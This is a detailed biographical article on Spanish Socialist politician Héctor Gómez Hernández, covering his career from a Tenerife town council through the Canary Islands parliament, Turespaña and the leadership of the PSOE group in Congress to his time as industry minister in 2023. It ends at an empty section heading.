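# Héctor Gómez Hernández: from Canary Islands politics to Spain's UN ambassador

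## From town councillor in Tenerife to head of Spain's tourism agency

Héctor Gómez Hernández (born 16 November 1978) is a Spanish Socialist politician who has been Spain's Permanent Representative, or ambassador, to the United Nations in New York since December 2023. He came to the post from party politics and had never been a career diplomat. He had previously been a town councillor, a regional deputy, the head of the national tourism agency, the leader of his party's group in parliament and, for eight months, a minister. Readers outside Spain are most likely to know of him because he co-led the UN negotiation that set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who report to the UN every year.

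Spain elects politicians at several levels, and Gómez has worked at most of them. Each municipality has a town council, whose governing members run areas such as youth or tourism. The Parliament of the Canary Islands passes laws for one of Spain's 17 self-governing regions and questions the regional government. The Congress of Deputies, in Madrid, is the lower house of the national parliament and votes the prime minister into office. Its members represent provinces, and Tenerife shares the province of Santa Cruz de Tenerife with three smaller islands, La Palma, La Gomera and El Hierro. Gómez belongs to the PSOE, the Spanish Socialist Workers' Party, which Pedro Sánchez has led during all of Gómez's national career. Party members in each region elect a general secretary as their leader.

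### Early life and the council of Guía de Isora

Gómez was born in Santa Cruz de Tenerife, the capital of Tenerife, and grew up in Guía de Isora, in the south of the island, according to Canarian Weekly's *The new Minister of Tourism for Spain is Hector Gomez from Tenerife* (2023). His official biography, *Permanent Representative* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), lists degrees in labour sciences, law and tourism management. An earlier profile in The Diplomat (2017), a Madrid news site on foreign affairs, describes the law and tourism qualifications as diplomas, but this may just be a difference in translation.

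The ministry says only that he worked in the private and public sectors before entering politics. The Diplomat adds that he made his career in tourism and worked at a National Health Service hospital in Surrey, England. Neither account names a tourism employer or describes his hospital job. He apparently worked in Surrey before joining the council, so he can hardly have been older than 24 at the time.

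He joined the council of Guía de Isora in 2003 as councillor for local development and youth. From 2007 to 2011 he was responsible for municipal development, a wider area that included tourism and employment as well as local development. The biographies list his titles but no measures he took as councillor.

Sources disagree on when Gómez served on the council. The Diplomat gives 2003 to 2011, while a 2023 profile gives 2015 to 2018. The profile probably confuses the council post with his seat in the regional parliament, which he held from 2015 to 2018 and for which official records give exact dates. The Diplomat has the fuller account and its dates are the better guide, although it wrongly gives his age in June 2017 as 35, when he was 38, and omits the years between 2011 and 2015.

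### The Parliament of the Canary Islands

Gómez took his seat in the Canary Islands parliament as a deputy for Tenerife on 23 June 2015 and resigned it with effect from 30 June 2018. The chamber's register, Parlamento de Canarias' *Excmo. Sr. Héctor Gómez Hernández*, also lists him as second secretary, which made him a member of the Mesa, the small bureau that runs the parliament's business. In Spanish parliaments the secretaries have a procedural role, checking the minutes and helping the president keep debates in order and votes correct. In December 2017, for instance, the first secretary explained why the deputies had to vote a second time on the board of the public broadcaster, and presented the candidates.

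A bureau member could still speak for his party, but he had to come down from the platform first, and the stenographers noted it each time Gómez took a seat among the other deputies. (Anyone searching the record should know that the conservative Popular Party had a deputy named Gómez Hernández in the same chamber.)

On 25 October 2016, Gómez asked the regional minister for public works, Chacón Martel, what had become of the port planned at Fonsalía, on the coast of his home municipality, Guía de Isora (Parlamento de Canarias, 2016). He said the project had more than twenty years of technical and political history. He argued that the existing port at Los Cristianos was blocked by the town around it and that Fonsalía would improve connections with El Hierro, La Palma and La Gomera. Chacón Martel replied that the regional government had asked the national environment ministry for the coastal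 land on 30 January 2015 and had sent more environmental papers that June. It had since asked for a meeting and was still waiting for an answer. He added that the island council also had a land-use plan to process. Gómez pointed out that Guía de Isora's own town plan already reserved land for a logistics area beside the island's ring road, and he urged the minister to get the port built as soon as possible.

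He was careful to present all this as a matter for the whole province, which is reasonable for a port serving four islands. The port was also a large public works project for the municipality where he had been in charge of local development.

The tone was friendly because the PSOE was then part of the regional government, and one of its politicians, Patricia Hernández, was vice-president. By the summer of 2017 the party was in opposition to a minority government led by Fernando Clavijo of Coalición Canaria, the Canarian nationalist party. Gómez's requests for information from this period reflect this change. The agenda for 23 May (Parlamento de Canarias, 2017) includes his question about why the government had not handed over papers on the Las Chafiras-Oroteanda road junction. Parlamento de Canarias also lists a similar later question about projects for the TF-5 motorway.

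Gómez gave the speech most relevant to his next job on 13 December 2017, in a debate on renewing the islands' older resorts. Román Rodríguez of Nueva Canarias, a left-leaning regional party, had called the debate. He opened by saying that tourism had grown from 25% of the Canarian economy in 2010 to 34.3% in 2016, and that it accounted, directly or indirectly, for almost 40% of jobs.

Gómez, speaking for the Socialists, told the regional tourism minister, Castellano, that private owners were investing in their hotels while the public spaces around them lagged behind. His examples from the south of Tenerife were the San Blas seafront, where San Miguel de Abona was still waiting for work, Costa del Silencio in Arona, and run-down parts of Adeje (Parlamento de Canarias, 2017). He also complained that the islands were progressing unevenly, with some island councils having a working strategy with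 private partners and others not. He thought it was the regional government's job to bring them into line, or the quality of the Canaries as a destination would vary more from island to island. He said the time to act was now, while competing countries were in difficulty.

Gómez's speech is competent and shows that he knows the resorts, but it offers few remedies. Rodríguez wanted 80 to 100 million euros of public investment a year, funded by a tourist tax. Gómez named no sum and did not address the tax before his time ran out. Rodríguez also went further on whether more tourism was desirable, a question Gómez would face again in Madrid. He said the government did nothing but count tourists, 16.2 million of them that year, and that nobody had shown that more would be better for the islands.

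### The 2017 contest for the regional leadership

In June 2017 Sánchez brought Gómez into the PSOE's national executive as secretary for international relations. The Diplomat reported at the time that Gómez also hoped to become the party's leader in the Canaries within weeks. The post was open because a temporary committee was running the regional party.

He did not get on the ballot. A candidate needed the signatures of 679 members, about a tenth of the membership. On 14 July, PSOE de Canarias' *El debate de primarias del PSOE tendrá lugar el 19 de julio* (2017) listed three people who had them: Ángel Víctor Torres, vice-president of the island council of Gran Canaria; Patricia Hernández, by then head of the Socialist group in the regional parliament; and Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a former national justice minister. The announcement does not mention Gómez, and it is not clear whether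 he dropped the idea or tried to collect signatures and fell short.

Members voted on 23 July. The party bulletin, Canarias Socialista's *Torres, secretario general* (2017), gave these provisional results:

| Candidate | Votes | Share | Share in Tenerife | Share in Gran Canaria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torres | 1,983 | 43.59% | 24.92% | 60.52% |
| Hernández | 1,462 | 32.14% | 45.57% | 18.37% |
| López Aguilar | 1,104 | 24.27% | 29.51% | 21.11% |

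Turnout was 67.56% of 6,775 members. Torres came last in Tenerife but won the region, largely because of votes from his own island. These results suggest that Gómez would have struggled. His base was in Tenerife, where Hernández took almost half the vote, and as a second candidate from the same parliamentary group, he would have competed with her for many of the same members. This is a guess based on the results, which don't show what he was thinking in June.

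### Turespaña

He stayed in the regional parliament for another year. Sánchez became prime minister at the beginning of June 2018, and on 29 June the cabinet appointed Gómez director general of Turespaña, the state agency that promotes Spain abroad as a tourist destination. Reyes Maroto, the minister for industry, trade and tourism, proposed him, according to Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 749/2018, de 29 de junio* (2018). Gómez gave up his regional seat on 30 June. The bureau on which he had sat took note of the resignation on 6 July and started the procedure for filling his place, as Parlamento de Canarias (2018) reported in its bulletin.

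According to its annual report for 2019, Turespaña studies what drives foreign demand for holidays in Spain and uses that knowledge to promote the country in the places visitors come from. The director general could therefore influence which markets Spain targeted and with what message, but he could not decide how many hotels were built or whether visitors paid a tax, since Spain's regions hold most of the powers over tourism in their territory. On national policy, he answered to the secretary of state for tourism, who in turn answered to the minister. When he arrived, the agency was already six months into its marketing plan for 2018 to 2020.

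Gómez's policy views in the job are known mainly from second-hand accounts. In August 2018, Ariagona González, a Socialist member of Lanzarote's island council, wrote a column titled *Good news for the tourism sector* about statements he had made to the online newspaper Canarias Ahora. According to González (2018), Gómez put quality before quantity and thought raising the amount each visitor spends should take priority over attracting more visitors. González welcomed this as a break with Coalición Canaria's promotional strategy and linked it to sustainability and Lanzarote's long-running debate about overdevelopment. If the islands earn the same income from fewer people, they need fewer beds, cars and building sites.

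González was a party colleague making a partisan point, however, and the contrast holds only for the Canaries. At Turespaña the idea was already policy. In its report for 2017, the year before Gómez arrived, Turespaña defined its job as attracting visitors who spend a lot and respect the places they visit, and it wanted them spread more evenly across the country and the year. The 2018 report took the same approach, with special attention to travellers from distant markets such as China and India, who bring in more money and tend to choose cities and culture. Turespaña admitted that flight connections and visas, which it did not control, limited how many would come. Gómez therefore endorsed an existing policy, and there is no sign that he changed its direction.

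From January to August 2018, total spending by visitors to Spain rose by 2.8% to 62,230 million euros, while arrivals slipped by 0.1% to 57.3 million, according to Ministerio de Industria, Comercio y Turismo's *Coyuntura Turística*. Average spending per day rose by 6.5% to 145 euros, but this overstates the gain per visitor because stays got shorter. Dividing total spending by arrivals gives a rise of only about 3% per visitor. Six of those eight months came before Gómez took office.

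The figures for the end of the year fit the theory less well. In November, Turespaña forecast in the Ministerio de Industria, Comercio y Turismo's *Informe Prospectivo del Turismo Internacional hacia España* (2018) that spending would grow by 2.5% in the last quarter and arrivals by 2.1%, which implied almost no growth in spending per visitor. December was far busier than forecast. The national statistics office's *Encuesta de Gasto Turístico* (INE, 2019) put total spending that month 11.4% above the year before and spending per visitor only 1.5% above it, so nearly all of the increase came from more visitors. In 2018 as a whole, foreign visitors spent 89,856 million euros, a rise of 3.3%.

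Sánchez again cited the number of arrivals at an industry forum in Madrid soon afterwards. He pointed to 82.6 million in 2018, another record, the journalist Daniel Gómez reported in *El turismo fue el salvavidas de los españoles cuando la crisis*. These numbers are weak evidence of whether Héctor Gómez did well or badly, because a promotion agency is one of many influences on where people take their holidays, and campaigns take longer to work than the time he spent at the agency.

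He left on 22 March 2019, after less than nine months. The decree, Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 185/2019, de 22 de marzo* (2019), thanks him for his services and gives no reason, but the calendar supplies a likely one. Spain held a general election on 28 April, and Gómez won a seat in the Congress of Deputies for Santa Cruz de Tenerife. (The English version of his official biography places that seat in the "Regional Legislature", which is a mistake.)

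## Party posts and the leadership of the Socialist group in Congress

### Secretary for international relations

Gómez joined the PSOE's national executive almost two years before he won his seat in Congress. Sánchez chose him for it in June 2017, a few weeks after winning back the party leadership in a primary. As secretary for international relations, Gómez handled the party's contacts with the foreign embassies in Madrid and prepared Sánchez's trips abroad. In his area, Iratxe García worked on EU affairs and Belén Fernández on development cooperation.

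The Diplomat called the appointment one of the surprises of the new executive. Gómez had no experience of diplomacy or foreign policy, and the closest thing the site found was a pacifist message on his Twitter account. Earlier secretaries, including Elena Valenciano and Carme Chacón, a former defence minister, had carried more weight in the party. Observers had expected a better-known name, such as Josep Borrell, a former president of the European Parliament. Gómez was a regional deputy, and within weeks he failed to get on the ballot for the leadership of his own region. It is not clear why Sánchez picked him.

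Gómez remained international secretary while he ran Turespaña and during his first years in Congress. The job probably shrank in June 2018, when Sánchez became prime minister and government officials took over Sánchez's official travel. Sources differ on when Gómez gave it up. Presidencia del Gobierno's *Perfiles de los nuevos ministros de Sanidad e Industria* (2023) lists him on the party executive as international secretary until 2022. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says he sat on the executive first as secretary and then as an automatic member because he led the parliamentary group. The ministry's version is probably right, and it would also explain the 2022 date, since he lost the group leadership that July.

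### Congress and the Council of Europe

The United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of Spain Presents Credentials* repeats the mistake about a "Regional Legislature" in the ministry's English biography, probably because Spanish officials supplied the details. The seat Gómez won in 2019 was in the national Congress, as both Presidencia del Gobierno and The Diplomat in Spain's *El exministro Héctor Gómez, primer embajador no diplomático ante la ONU* (2023) confirm. The UN text is also inconsistent, because it mentions his leadership of the Socialist group in Congress in 2021 and his re-election in July 2023 but no first election to that chamber.

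In Congress he became the Socialists' spokesperson on the Foreign Affairs Committee. He also represented Spain in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. PACE's *Mr Héctor Gómez Hernández* dates his mandate from 30 September 2019 to 23 January 2022. He sat with the Socialists, Democrats and Greens and worked in English. He served on the legal affairs and human rights committee until March 2020, then moved to the committee on political affairs and democracy.

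He also headed the Spanish delegation to the Conference on the Future of Europe, an EU consultation in 2021 and 2022 in which citizens and politicians debated reforms to the union.

These are mostly titles and dates, and they show little about his foreign policy views. But they weaken the 2017 objection, because by the start of 2022 he had more than two years' experience of an international assembly, more than many party politicians have when they become ambassadors.

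### Leading the Socialist group

In September 2021 Gómez replaced Adriana Lastra as group spokesperson, the member of Congress who leads a party's group and speaks for it in the main debates. Lastra was also the PSOE's deputy leader, and the change let her concentrate on the party. In *Sánchez clears responsibilities and shakes up the PSOE to curb its erosion*, the journalist Collado (2022) traced the arrangement to the summer of 2021, when Sánchez rebuilt his government and the teams around it.

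The PSOE governed in coalition with Unidas Podemos, a party to its left, but the two did not have a majority. To pass a law they needed votes from smaller parties, including Basque and Catalan nationalists, and the parties that supported them could change from one vote to the next. In this situation a group spokesperson has to keep his own deputies together, find out how the other groups intend to vote and help win the remaining votes needed. He shares the bargaining with ministers and party officials, so it is often hard to tell who secured a particular deal.

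The public side of the job is easier to follow. In a 2022 debate with Prime Minister Sánchez, Gómez spoke for the Socialists after the smallest parties, and Sánchez replied, according to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados.

He was also expected to attack the opposition. Soon after taking over, he told about 200 members of the party's youth wing that Pablo Casado, leader of the Popular Party (PP), was encouraging hatred. He accused Casado of meeting Moroccan nationalists who claim Ceuta and Melilla, two Spanish cities on the North African coast. El Faro de Melilla, which covered the speech, reported that Casado had spoken online with the leaders of two Moroccan parties, at least one of which does claim the cities, and had asked for closer ties on trade, security and other matters. Gómez also complained that the PSOE had nobody to talk to about renewing the body that governs the judiciary,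 a step that required the PP's votes.

### The labour reform vote

On 3 February 2022 Congress voted on the government's labour reform, which aimed to reduce insecure work. The government had issued it in December as a decree-law, a measure that takes effect immediately but lapses unless Congress upholds it. Euronews (2022) reported that some of the government's usual allies, including the Catalan pro-independence party ERC, refused to support the reform. The government therefore sought support from other parties, including the liberal Ciudadanos and UPN, a conservative party from Navarre with two deputies.

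UPN's leader had promised the votes of the party's two deputies, which should have produced a majority of 176 to 173, according to Ara's *Confusion in the Spanish Parliament*. But the deputies, Carlos García Adanero and Sergio Sayas, defied their party and voted against the reform. It would have failed by one vote if Alberto Casero, a PP deputy voting remotely, had not been recorded in favour.

| | For | Against |
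|---|---|---|
| Expected result | 176 | 173 |
| After the two UPN deputies switched | 174 | 175 |
| Final result, with Casero's vote | 175 | 174 |

The reform lost by 166 to 169 among the deputies in the chamber, but the 14 remote votes, nine for and five against, gave it a majority. The Speaker, Meritxell Batet, first announced that Congress had repealed the decree, and the PP and Vox, a party further to the right, applauded. Her staff then corrected her. The Socialists and the ministers stood and applauded at length, according to the official record (Congreso de los Diputados, 2022).

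Casero blamed a computer error. According to La Prensa Latina's *Spain passes key labor reform after opposition deputy voting error*, he said he had voted no but the certificate on his screen then showed a yes. Before the vote in the chamber, PP leaders asked Batet to let him vote again in person, but she refused, saying the remote vote was valid. A report by the secretary general of Congress found no technical fault and noted that Casero had broken with his party's line in three other votes that evening. It attributed the yes vote to his own mistake, which seems the likelier explanation.

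The opposition had a better argument about procedure. Rules from 2012 required a telephone call to check each remote vote, and the PP said nobody had called Casero. Batet also told the chamber that its bureau had been able to look into the matter, although the bureau held no formal meeting that day. The secretary general's report relied on newer rules from the pandemic. Vox appealed to Spain's constitutional court, which rejected the appeal in Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 137/2024, de 6 de noviembre de 2024* (2024) because Casero had not himself asked in time to cancel his remote vote and vote in person. The decision was not unanimous.

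Gómez's visible part in this was small. Yolanda Díaz, the labour minister, presented the reform, and another Socialist deputy, Peña Camarero, spoke for the group. Santos Cerdán, a senior party official, seems to have negotiated the deal with UPN. Ground News' *Cerdán Negotiated with Esparza UPN's Failed Support for Labor Reform*, an aggregator's summary of a Navarre newspaper report, attributes this to recordings that police obtained in a later corruption investigation. The evidence is second-hand, but it fits how parties usually divide the work.

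As group leader, Gómez shared responsibility for knowing the numbers, but it is hard to blame him much for this failure, since even UPN's leader misjudged how the party's two deputies would vote. He also doesn't deserve much credit for the victory, which depended on an opponent's mistake.

### Official secrets and the Pegasus affair

In April 2022 the government faced accusations that the state had spied on about sixty people linked to the Catalan independence movement, using Pegasus, a program that gives its operator access to a target's phone. The committee through which deputies could examine classified matters had not met for two years. Electing its members required a large majority, and the right would not vote for candidates from some pro-independence parties. On 26 April Batet lowered the requirement to an absolute majority, 175 votes.

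The election took place two days later. Each deputy could write down up to ten names, all from different groups. Congreso de los Diputados (2022) gives the full result:

| Deputy | Party | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Cuca Gamarra | PP | 282 |
| Héctor Gómez | PSOE | 280 |
| Edmundo Bal | Ciudadanos | 276 |
| Aitor Esteban | PNV (Basque nationalist) | 275 |
| Pablo Echenique | Unidas Podemos | 272 |
| Iván Espinosa de los Monteros | Vox | 270 |
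| Gabriel Rufián | ERC (Catalan pro-independence) | 186 |
| Míriam Nogueras | Junts (Catalan pro-independence) | 186 |
| Mertxe Aizpurua | EH Bildu (Basque pro-independence) | 186 |
| Albert Botran | CUP (Catalan pro-independence) | 185 |

The last four were elected with about ten votes more than they needed. Gómez's 280 votes must have included many from the right, probably mostly from the PP, which had said it would reject only certain candidates. His own election was therefore never in doubt, and the argument was about the other candidates for the committee.

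Inés Arrimadas, the leader of Ciudadanos, said the government was handing over national security in return for votes on a decree that week. The PP made a similar charge and argued that people who wanted to break up the state should not see its secrets. Congress passed a decree the same day, but this doesn't prove a trade. The other side replied that all deputies represent the public equally, and that ERC had sat on the committee in 2017, when the PP was in government. Íñigo Errejón, a left-wing deputy, supported the change but expected little from it, saying everyone knew that the committee heard about everything except secrets.

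Gómez didn't speak in this debate either. Crespín Rubio argued for the Socialists that the committee would strengthen parliament's control over the government. Gómez was the group's candidate and took the seat. Most of the other parties also chose the deputy who led or spoke for their group, so he probably got the seat because of his position in the group. The committee meets in private, and what he asked or learned there is not public.

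### Replacement by Patxi López

Gómez served as spokesperson for ten months. In July 2022 Lastra resigned as the PSOE's deputy leader, citing personal reasons connected with a high-risk pregnancy. María Jesús Montero, the finance minister, took her place, and Patxi López replaced Gómez. MiraCorredor's *La ministra María Jesús Montero será la número dos del PSOE*, drawing on the news agency Efe, reported that the party had just done badly in the Andalusian regional election and that some leading Socialists wanted changes.

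Lastra's pregnancy explains her departure but not why Gómez lost a different job. Collado thought Sánchez was blaming the party's managers for problems the government had created. The PP was ahead in the polls, local and regional elections were due the following May, and Sánchez needed better-known faces. Collado also wrote that Lastra and Gómez owed all their standing in the party to their appointment by Sánchez.

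The column's point about Gómez is reasonable, though it is hostile to Sánchez throughout. Gómez had a modest base in Tenerife and no faction in the national party. López had been head of the Basque government and, briefly, Speaker of Congress, and had run against Sánchez for the party leadership in 2017. Sánchez had promoted Gómez but replaced him with López, presumably because López was better known.

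The episode shows how much Gómez's career depended on Sánchez, who was behind his main appointments from 2017 onwards. This support helped him rise quickly but gave him little protection when Sánchez wanted someone else in his latest post. Even his seat in Congress depended partly on the party, because Spaniards vote for fixed lists of candidates.

It has also lost much of its value. Sánchez resigned as party leader after losing the general election of 29 November 2026. He left no clear successor, according to Cruz Martín's *Un PSOE huérfano de Sánchez, ante el reto de reinventarse* (2026). El Español's *Armengol acepta presidir la comisión gestora del PSOE* (2026) reports that Francina Armengol, the Speaker of Congress, agreed to run the party until it elects a new leader.

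Gómez's demotion in 2022 was modest, however. He became chair of the Constitutional Committee, a more procedural job in which he ran meetings instead of leading the party in debate. On 3 March 2023, for example, he opened a session with Félix Bolaños, the minister for relations with parliament, and then called the speakers in turn (Congreso de los Diputados, 2023). Bolaños said the chamber had passed 199 legislative measures since the last election despite being so divided, and thanked the groups that had been willing to negotiate. Sayas, one of the two deputies who had broken UPN's promise on the labour reform, replied first and accused the government of improvisation and of damaging democracy.

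Bolaños also announced 117 measures for the rest of the year, including a new law on industry. Later that month, Sánchez appointed Gómez minister for industry, which made him responsible for that law.

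## Minister of Industry, Trade and Tourism, March to November 2023

On 27 March 2023 Sánchez named Gómez to replace Reyes Maroto as Minister of Industry, Trade and Tourism. *Real Decreto 202/2023, de 27 de marzo* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023) formalised the appointment. Maroto was leaving to run for mayor of Madrid in the local elections of 28 May. Sánchez also named a new health minister that day to replace Carolina Darias, who was leaving to run for mayor of Las Palmas de Gran Canaria.

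Sánchez said little about why he had chosen Gómez. In La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez announces changes in the Health and Industry, Trade and Tourism* (2023), a statement from the prime minister's office, he called both new ministers "excellent public servants" with impeccable records. The statement adds that Gómez had already worked under Maroto, which he did at Turespaña. The Diplomat in Spain described him as one of Sánchez's closest supporters and pointed out that Sánchez had made no other changes to the cabinet. Geography may also have counted, since Darias was from the Canary Islands and Mallorca Global Mag remarked that Gómez would keep the islands' place in the government.

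Tourism businesses welcomed Gómez's appointment. According to Majorca Daily Bulletin's *The islands take over tourism*, the tourism companies' association Exceltur praised his "excellent" pairing with Rosana Morillo, the secretary of state for tourism. María Frontera, who led Mallorca's hoteliers, said Gómez understood the islands' problems. The newspaper's columnist thought it almost unheard of for Spain to have a tourism minister who knew the trade. But he repeated an old complaint that governments always combine tourism with something else, and warned that the appointment might have come rather late, with a general election due at the end of the year.

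Gómez took over on 28 March and promised to continue Maroto's work, Tenerife Weekly reported. Maroto told him that inflation was the biggest worry.

### The limits on a caretaker minister

The election came sooner than the columnist expected. After the PSOE did badly in the local and regional elections of 28 May, Sánchez dissolved parliament at the end of the month. Spain voted on 23 July but had no new government until November. Gómez therefore had about two months as a minister with a sitting parliament, almost two more with full powers but no parliament to pass laws, and four as a caretaker.

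Spain's law on the government, published by Boletín Oficial del Estado (1997), sets the rules for a caretaker government. A government becomes a caretaker after a general election, not when parliament is dissolved, and stays on until the next one takes office. It must keep to ordinary business. It may take other measures only in urgent cases or in the general interest, and it has to justify them. It cannot approve a budget bill or send any other bill to parliament.

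This mattered most for the new industry law. Sánchez listed it in March among Maroto's achievements, although Bolaños had told Congress earlier that month that it was still to come. It had not passed when parliament was dissolved. After the election, Gómez could not send Congress a bill, but he could still spend money under existing programmes, many of them paid for by the EU's pandemic recovery fund.

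### Aid for electric vehicles and small firms

The largest of these programmes, PERTE VEC, subsidises the production of electric vehicles, batteries and parts. Maroto's ministry had run a first call for projects in 2022. For the second, the European Commission approved 837 million euros of aid for batteries on 11 May (Ministerio de Industria, Comercio y Turismo, *La Comisión Europea autoriza 837 M€ para la producción de baterías*, 2023). On 21 June the ministry promised about 3,000 million euros across the second and third calls, and Gómez said he was convinced that companies would use all of it.

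The ministry published the rules on 7 July. The new call dropped the 2022 requirement that companies form a group around a lead project, and the ministry handled applications in order of arrival. According to Crónica Económica, carmakers welcomed an assurance from the programme's commissioner that the money would be paid whatever the result of the election. Four days after the vote, the ministry opened a second line of aid, for vehicles and components. This was probably within a caretaker's powers, since the rules were already in place and left the minister little discretion.

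Applications for PERTE VEC II closed on 15 September. The figures below come from announcements by the Ministerio de Industria, Comercio y Turismo, including *Industria cierra la convocatoria del PERTE VEC II con 186 solicitudes* (2023).

| | Batteries | Vehicles and components |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | €837m | €559m |
| Applications | 48 | 138 |
| Grants requested | €909m | €892m |
| Loans requested | €166m | €319m |
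| Awarded by 10 November | €528.7m in grants, €100m in loans | First provisional decisions due in December |

Envision, which planned a battery factory, got the largest reported award, with a grant of 200 million euros and all 100 million euros of the loans, according to Smartgridsinfo (2023). SEAT got 47 million euros for its Martorell plant.

On 10 November the Ministerio de Industria, Comercio y Turismo declared in *Éxito del VEC II* (2023) that the battery budget was exhausted, and Gómez said he had kept the promise he made on taking office. The first claim is fair for the grants, since the ministry had awarded more than 95% of them. But grants and loans together came to about 629 million euros, three quarters of the 837 million announced in May. Companies wanted far more in grants than the ministry had but seem to have had little interest in its loans.

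An award also did not guarantee that a factory would be built. The carmaker Stellantis received 66.3 million euros in the November round, most of it for a battery plant in Zaragoza. In a statement published by the ministry, Stellantis praised Spain but said it was still working with the government on ways to reach the level of aid its projects needed. The ministry responded by promising a third call in early 2024, worth more than 1,200 million euros, compared with a figure of more than 1,450 million in June.

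That call and the decisions on vehicles and components fell to his successor, Jordi Hereu. Hereu's ministry added another 25 million euros to the 2023 programme as late as September 2024 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2024). Gómez neither started nor finished the programme, but he can take credit for issuing the second call and awarding most of the battery grants in six months, during an election.

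The sums for small firms were lower. In May the government approved 98.5 million euros for ENISA, a public lender to new and innovative companies, which expected to support about 470 projects. On 4 July the cabinet authorised more than 214 million euros for training and digital technology, including 24.4 million to help about 3,000 industrial firms modernise.

### Tourism and the Canary Islands resorts

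In the regional parliament in 2017, Gómez had complained that public spaces in the older resorts lagged behind the hotels. By the time he became minister, Spain had a programme to deal with this. It paid for work on ageing tourist infrastructure, beaches, footpaths and other public spaces in the Canary and Balearic Islands, Ceuta and Melilla. It also paid for training and promotion.

Maroto arranged this funding before Gómez took office. Her ministry approved a first package of 46 million euros for the four territories for 2021 and another of 110 million in June 2022, of which the Canaries got 50 million (Ministerio de Industria, Comercio y Turismo, *El Gobierno aprueba 110 millones de euros para mejorar la competitividad*, 2022). Morillo and the regional tourism minister, Yaiza Castilla, signed an agreement for a further 30 million on 30 December 2022. The official gazette published it on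 14 April 2023, when Gómez was in office, but Morillo had signed the order to publish it eleven days before Gómez's appointment (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Resolución de 16 de marzo de 2023*, 2023).

The Canaries' share eventually reached 100 million euros, but spending it proved difficult. In October 2024 Hereu and the new regional tourism minister, Jessica de León, loosened the conditions and moved money between projects. De León said the aim was to keep the 100 million in the islands, according to Ministerio de Industria y Turismo's *El ministro Hereu y la consejera de Turismo de Canarias* (2024). The regional government was responsible for carrying out the projects, so the delay was not mainly Gómez's fault, though he doesn't seem to have sped them up.

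On 17 July, six days before the election, Gómez met business leaders in Santa Cruz de Tenerife and called for more political unity and more cooperation with private companies to modernise the islands. Santiago Sesé, president of the chamber of commerce, said it helped to have a minister who knew Tenerife. He also asked for faster delivery of EU money, an overhaul of Tenerife South airport, rules on holiday rentals and compensation for the cost of shipping goods, Tenerife Weekly reported. Businesses also raised the port of Fonsalía, which Gómez had urged the regional government to build in 2016.

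The ministry's own account of the day, *Héctor Gómez destaca la gestión del Gobierno para potenciar el crecimiento* (Ministerio de Industria, Comercio y Turismo, 2023), concentrates on his promises to small firms, such as a public digital platform for electronic invoices and better tax treatment for the self-employed. These promises read more like a manifesto than a ministry's programme. The account leaves out the port, the airport and the rentals.

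### The presidency of the EU Council

Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 member states agree on laws, from July to December 2023. The country holding the presidency chairs most meetings, drafts compromises and negotiates with the European Parliament on behalf of the other governments. Diplomats in Brussels do much of the bargaining, and ministers tend to take part when there is a decision to make or announce.

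Gómez presented Spain's plans to three committees of the European Parliament on 19 September. He appeared before the trade committee alone, the tourism committee with Transport Minister Raquel Sánchez, and the industry committee with Deputy Prime Minister Nadia Calviño.

Gómez had least room to act on trade, because the European Commission negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU. He told the committee that the EU should move ahead with the agreements it had already negotiated with Chile, Mexico and Mercosur, a South American bloc (Ministerio de Industria, Comercio y Turismo, *El ministro Héctor Gómez expone en el Parlamento Europeo las prioridades*, 2023). Trade ministers discussed Mercosur again in Valencia on 20 October, but the EU did not conclude the agreement that year. Gómez also spoke for the presidency when the Council authorised talks with the United States on critical minerals.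 In a statement carried by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, he said a deal would help the EU diversify its suppliers and give it the same status as US free trade partners under an American tax credit for clean vehicles.

#### Euro 7

The presidency's most disputed result in his area was the Council's position on Euro 7, limits on pollution from new vehicles. Ministers adopted it in Brussels on 25 September. The Commission had proposed stricter limits, starting in 2025. Spain's compromise kept the existing exhaust limits and test conditions for cars and vans and slightly tightened the limits for heavy vehicles. It also covered particles from brakes and tyres and set minimum standards for how long batteries last. Cars would have until 2027 to comply and trucks until 2029, according to La Moncloa's *EU countries agree on Spanish presidency proposal for new Euro 7 car* (2023).

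Denmark refused to support the Council's Euro 7 text. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2023), the Danish government said the benefits of the Commission's version would have outweighed its costs by almost four to one, and called the new text a significant step back. Ireland abstained for similar reasons. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts a negotiating mandate for EURO 7 regulation* reported that Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and the Netherlands also thought the text too weak. The carmakers' association ACEA, by contrast, complained that even this version would bring "enormous additional costs".

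Gómez replied that the text balanced manufacturers' costs against cleaner air and set "realistic" limits while the industry prepared for clean cars in 2035. He also said it improved the regulation's environmental benefits, which is true compared with the rules already in force but not with the Commission's proposal. Spain has a large car industry, and his ministry was paying carmakers to switch to electric models, so he had good reason not to make them spend more on petrol engines. But the presidency also needed a qualified majority. Most governments called the text balanced, and a stricter one might not have passed.

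Gómez probably attended the meeting but may not have chaired it. A preview, Agence Europe's *Divided, EU27 are called upon to adopt their position on ‘EURO 7’*, said that he would not. The official summary, Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry), 25 September 2023* (2023), quotes him on Euro 7 and on new rules for protecting industrial designs, which ministers agreed the same day. The Diplomat in Spain's *EU agrees Spanish proposal to delay car and truck emission reductions* (2023) includes a ministry photograph of him with Raúl Fuentes, Spain's deputy ambassador to the EU. Fuentes or someone else may have chaired the meeting instead.

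#### Critical raw materials

On 13 November the Council and the Parliament agreed on the Critical Raw Materials Act, which is meant to make the EU less dependent on imports of materials its industries need. Gómez had no visible part in the deal, although he was industry minister. Sweden had secured the governments' common position on 30 June, a few hours before handing the Council presidency to Spain. Fuentes then negotiated for the Council and Nicola Beer for the Parliament, according to Table.Media's *CRMA* (2023).

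The Council and Parliament needed three rounds of talks. According to the EEAS's *Council and Parliament strike provisional deal to reinforce the supply of critical* (2023), the final version added aluminium to the list of strategic materials, strengthened the recycling target and required large users to assess their supply risks. Teresa Ribera, the minister for the ecological transition, made Spain's public statement rather than Gómez. The Parliament approved the text on 12 December, after Gómez had left the government.

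#### The Palma declaration

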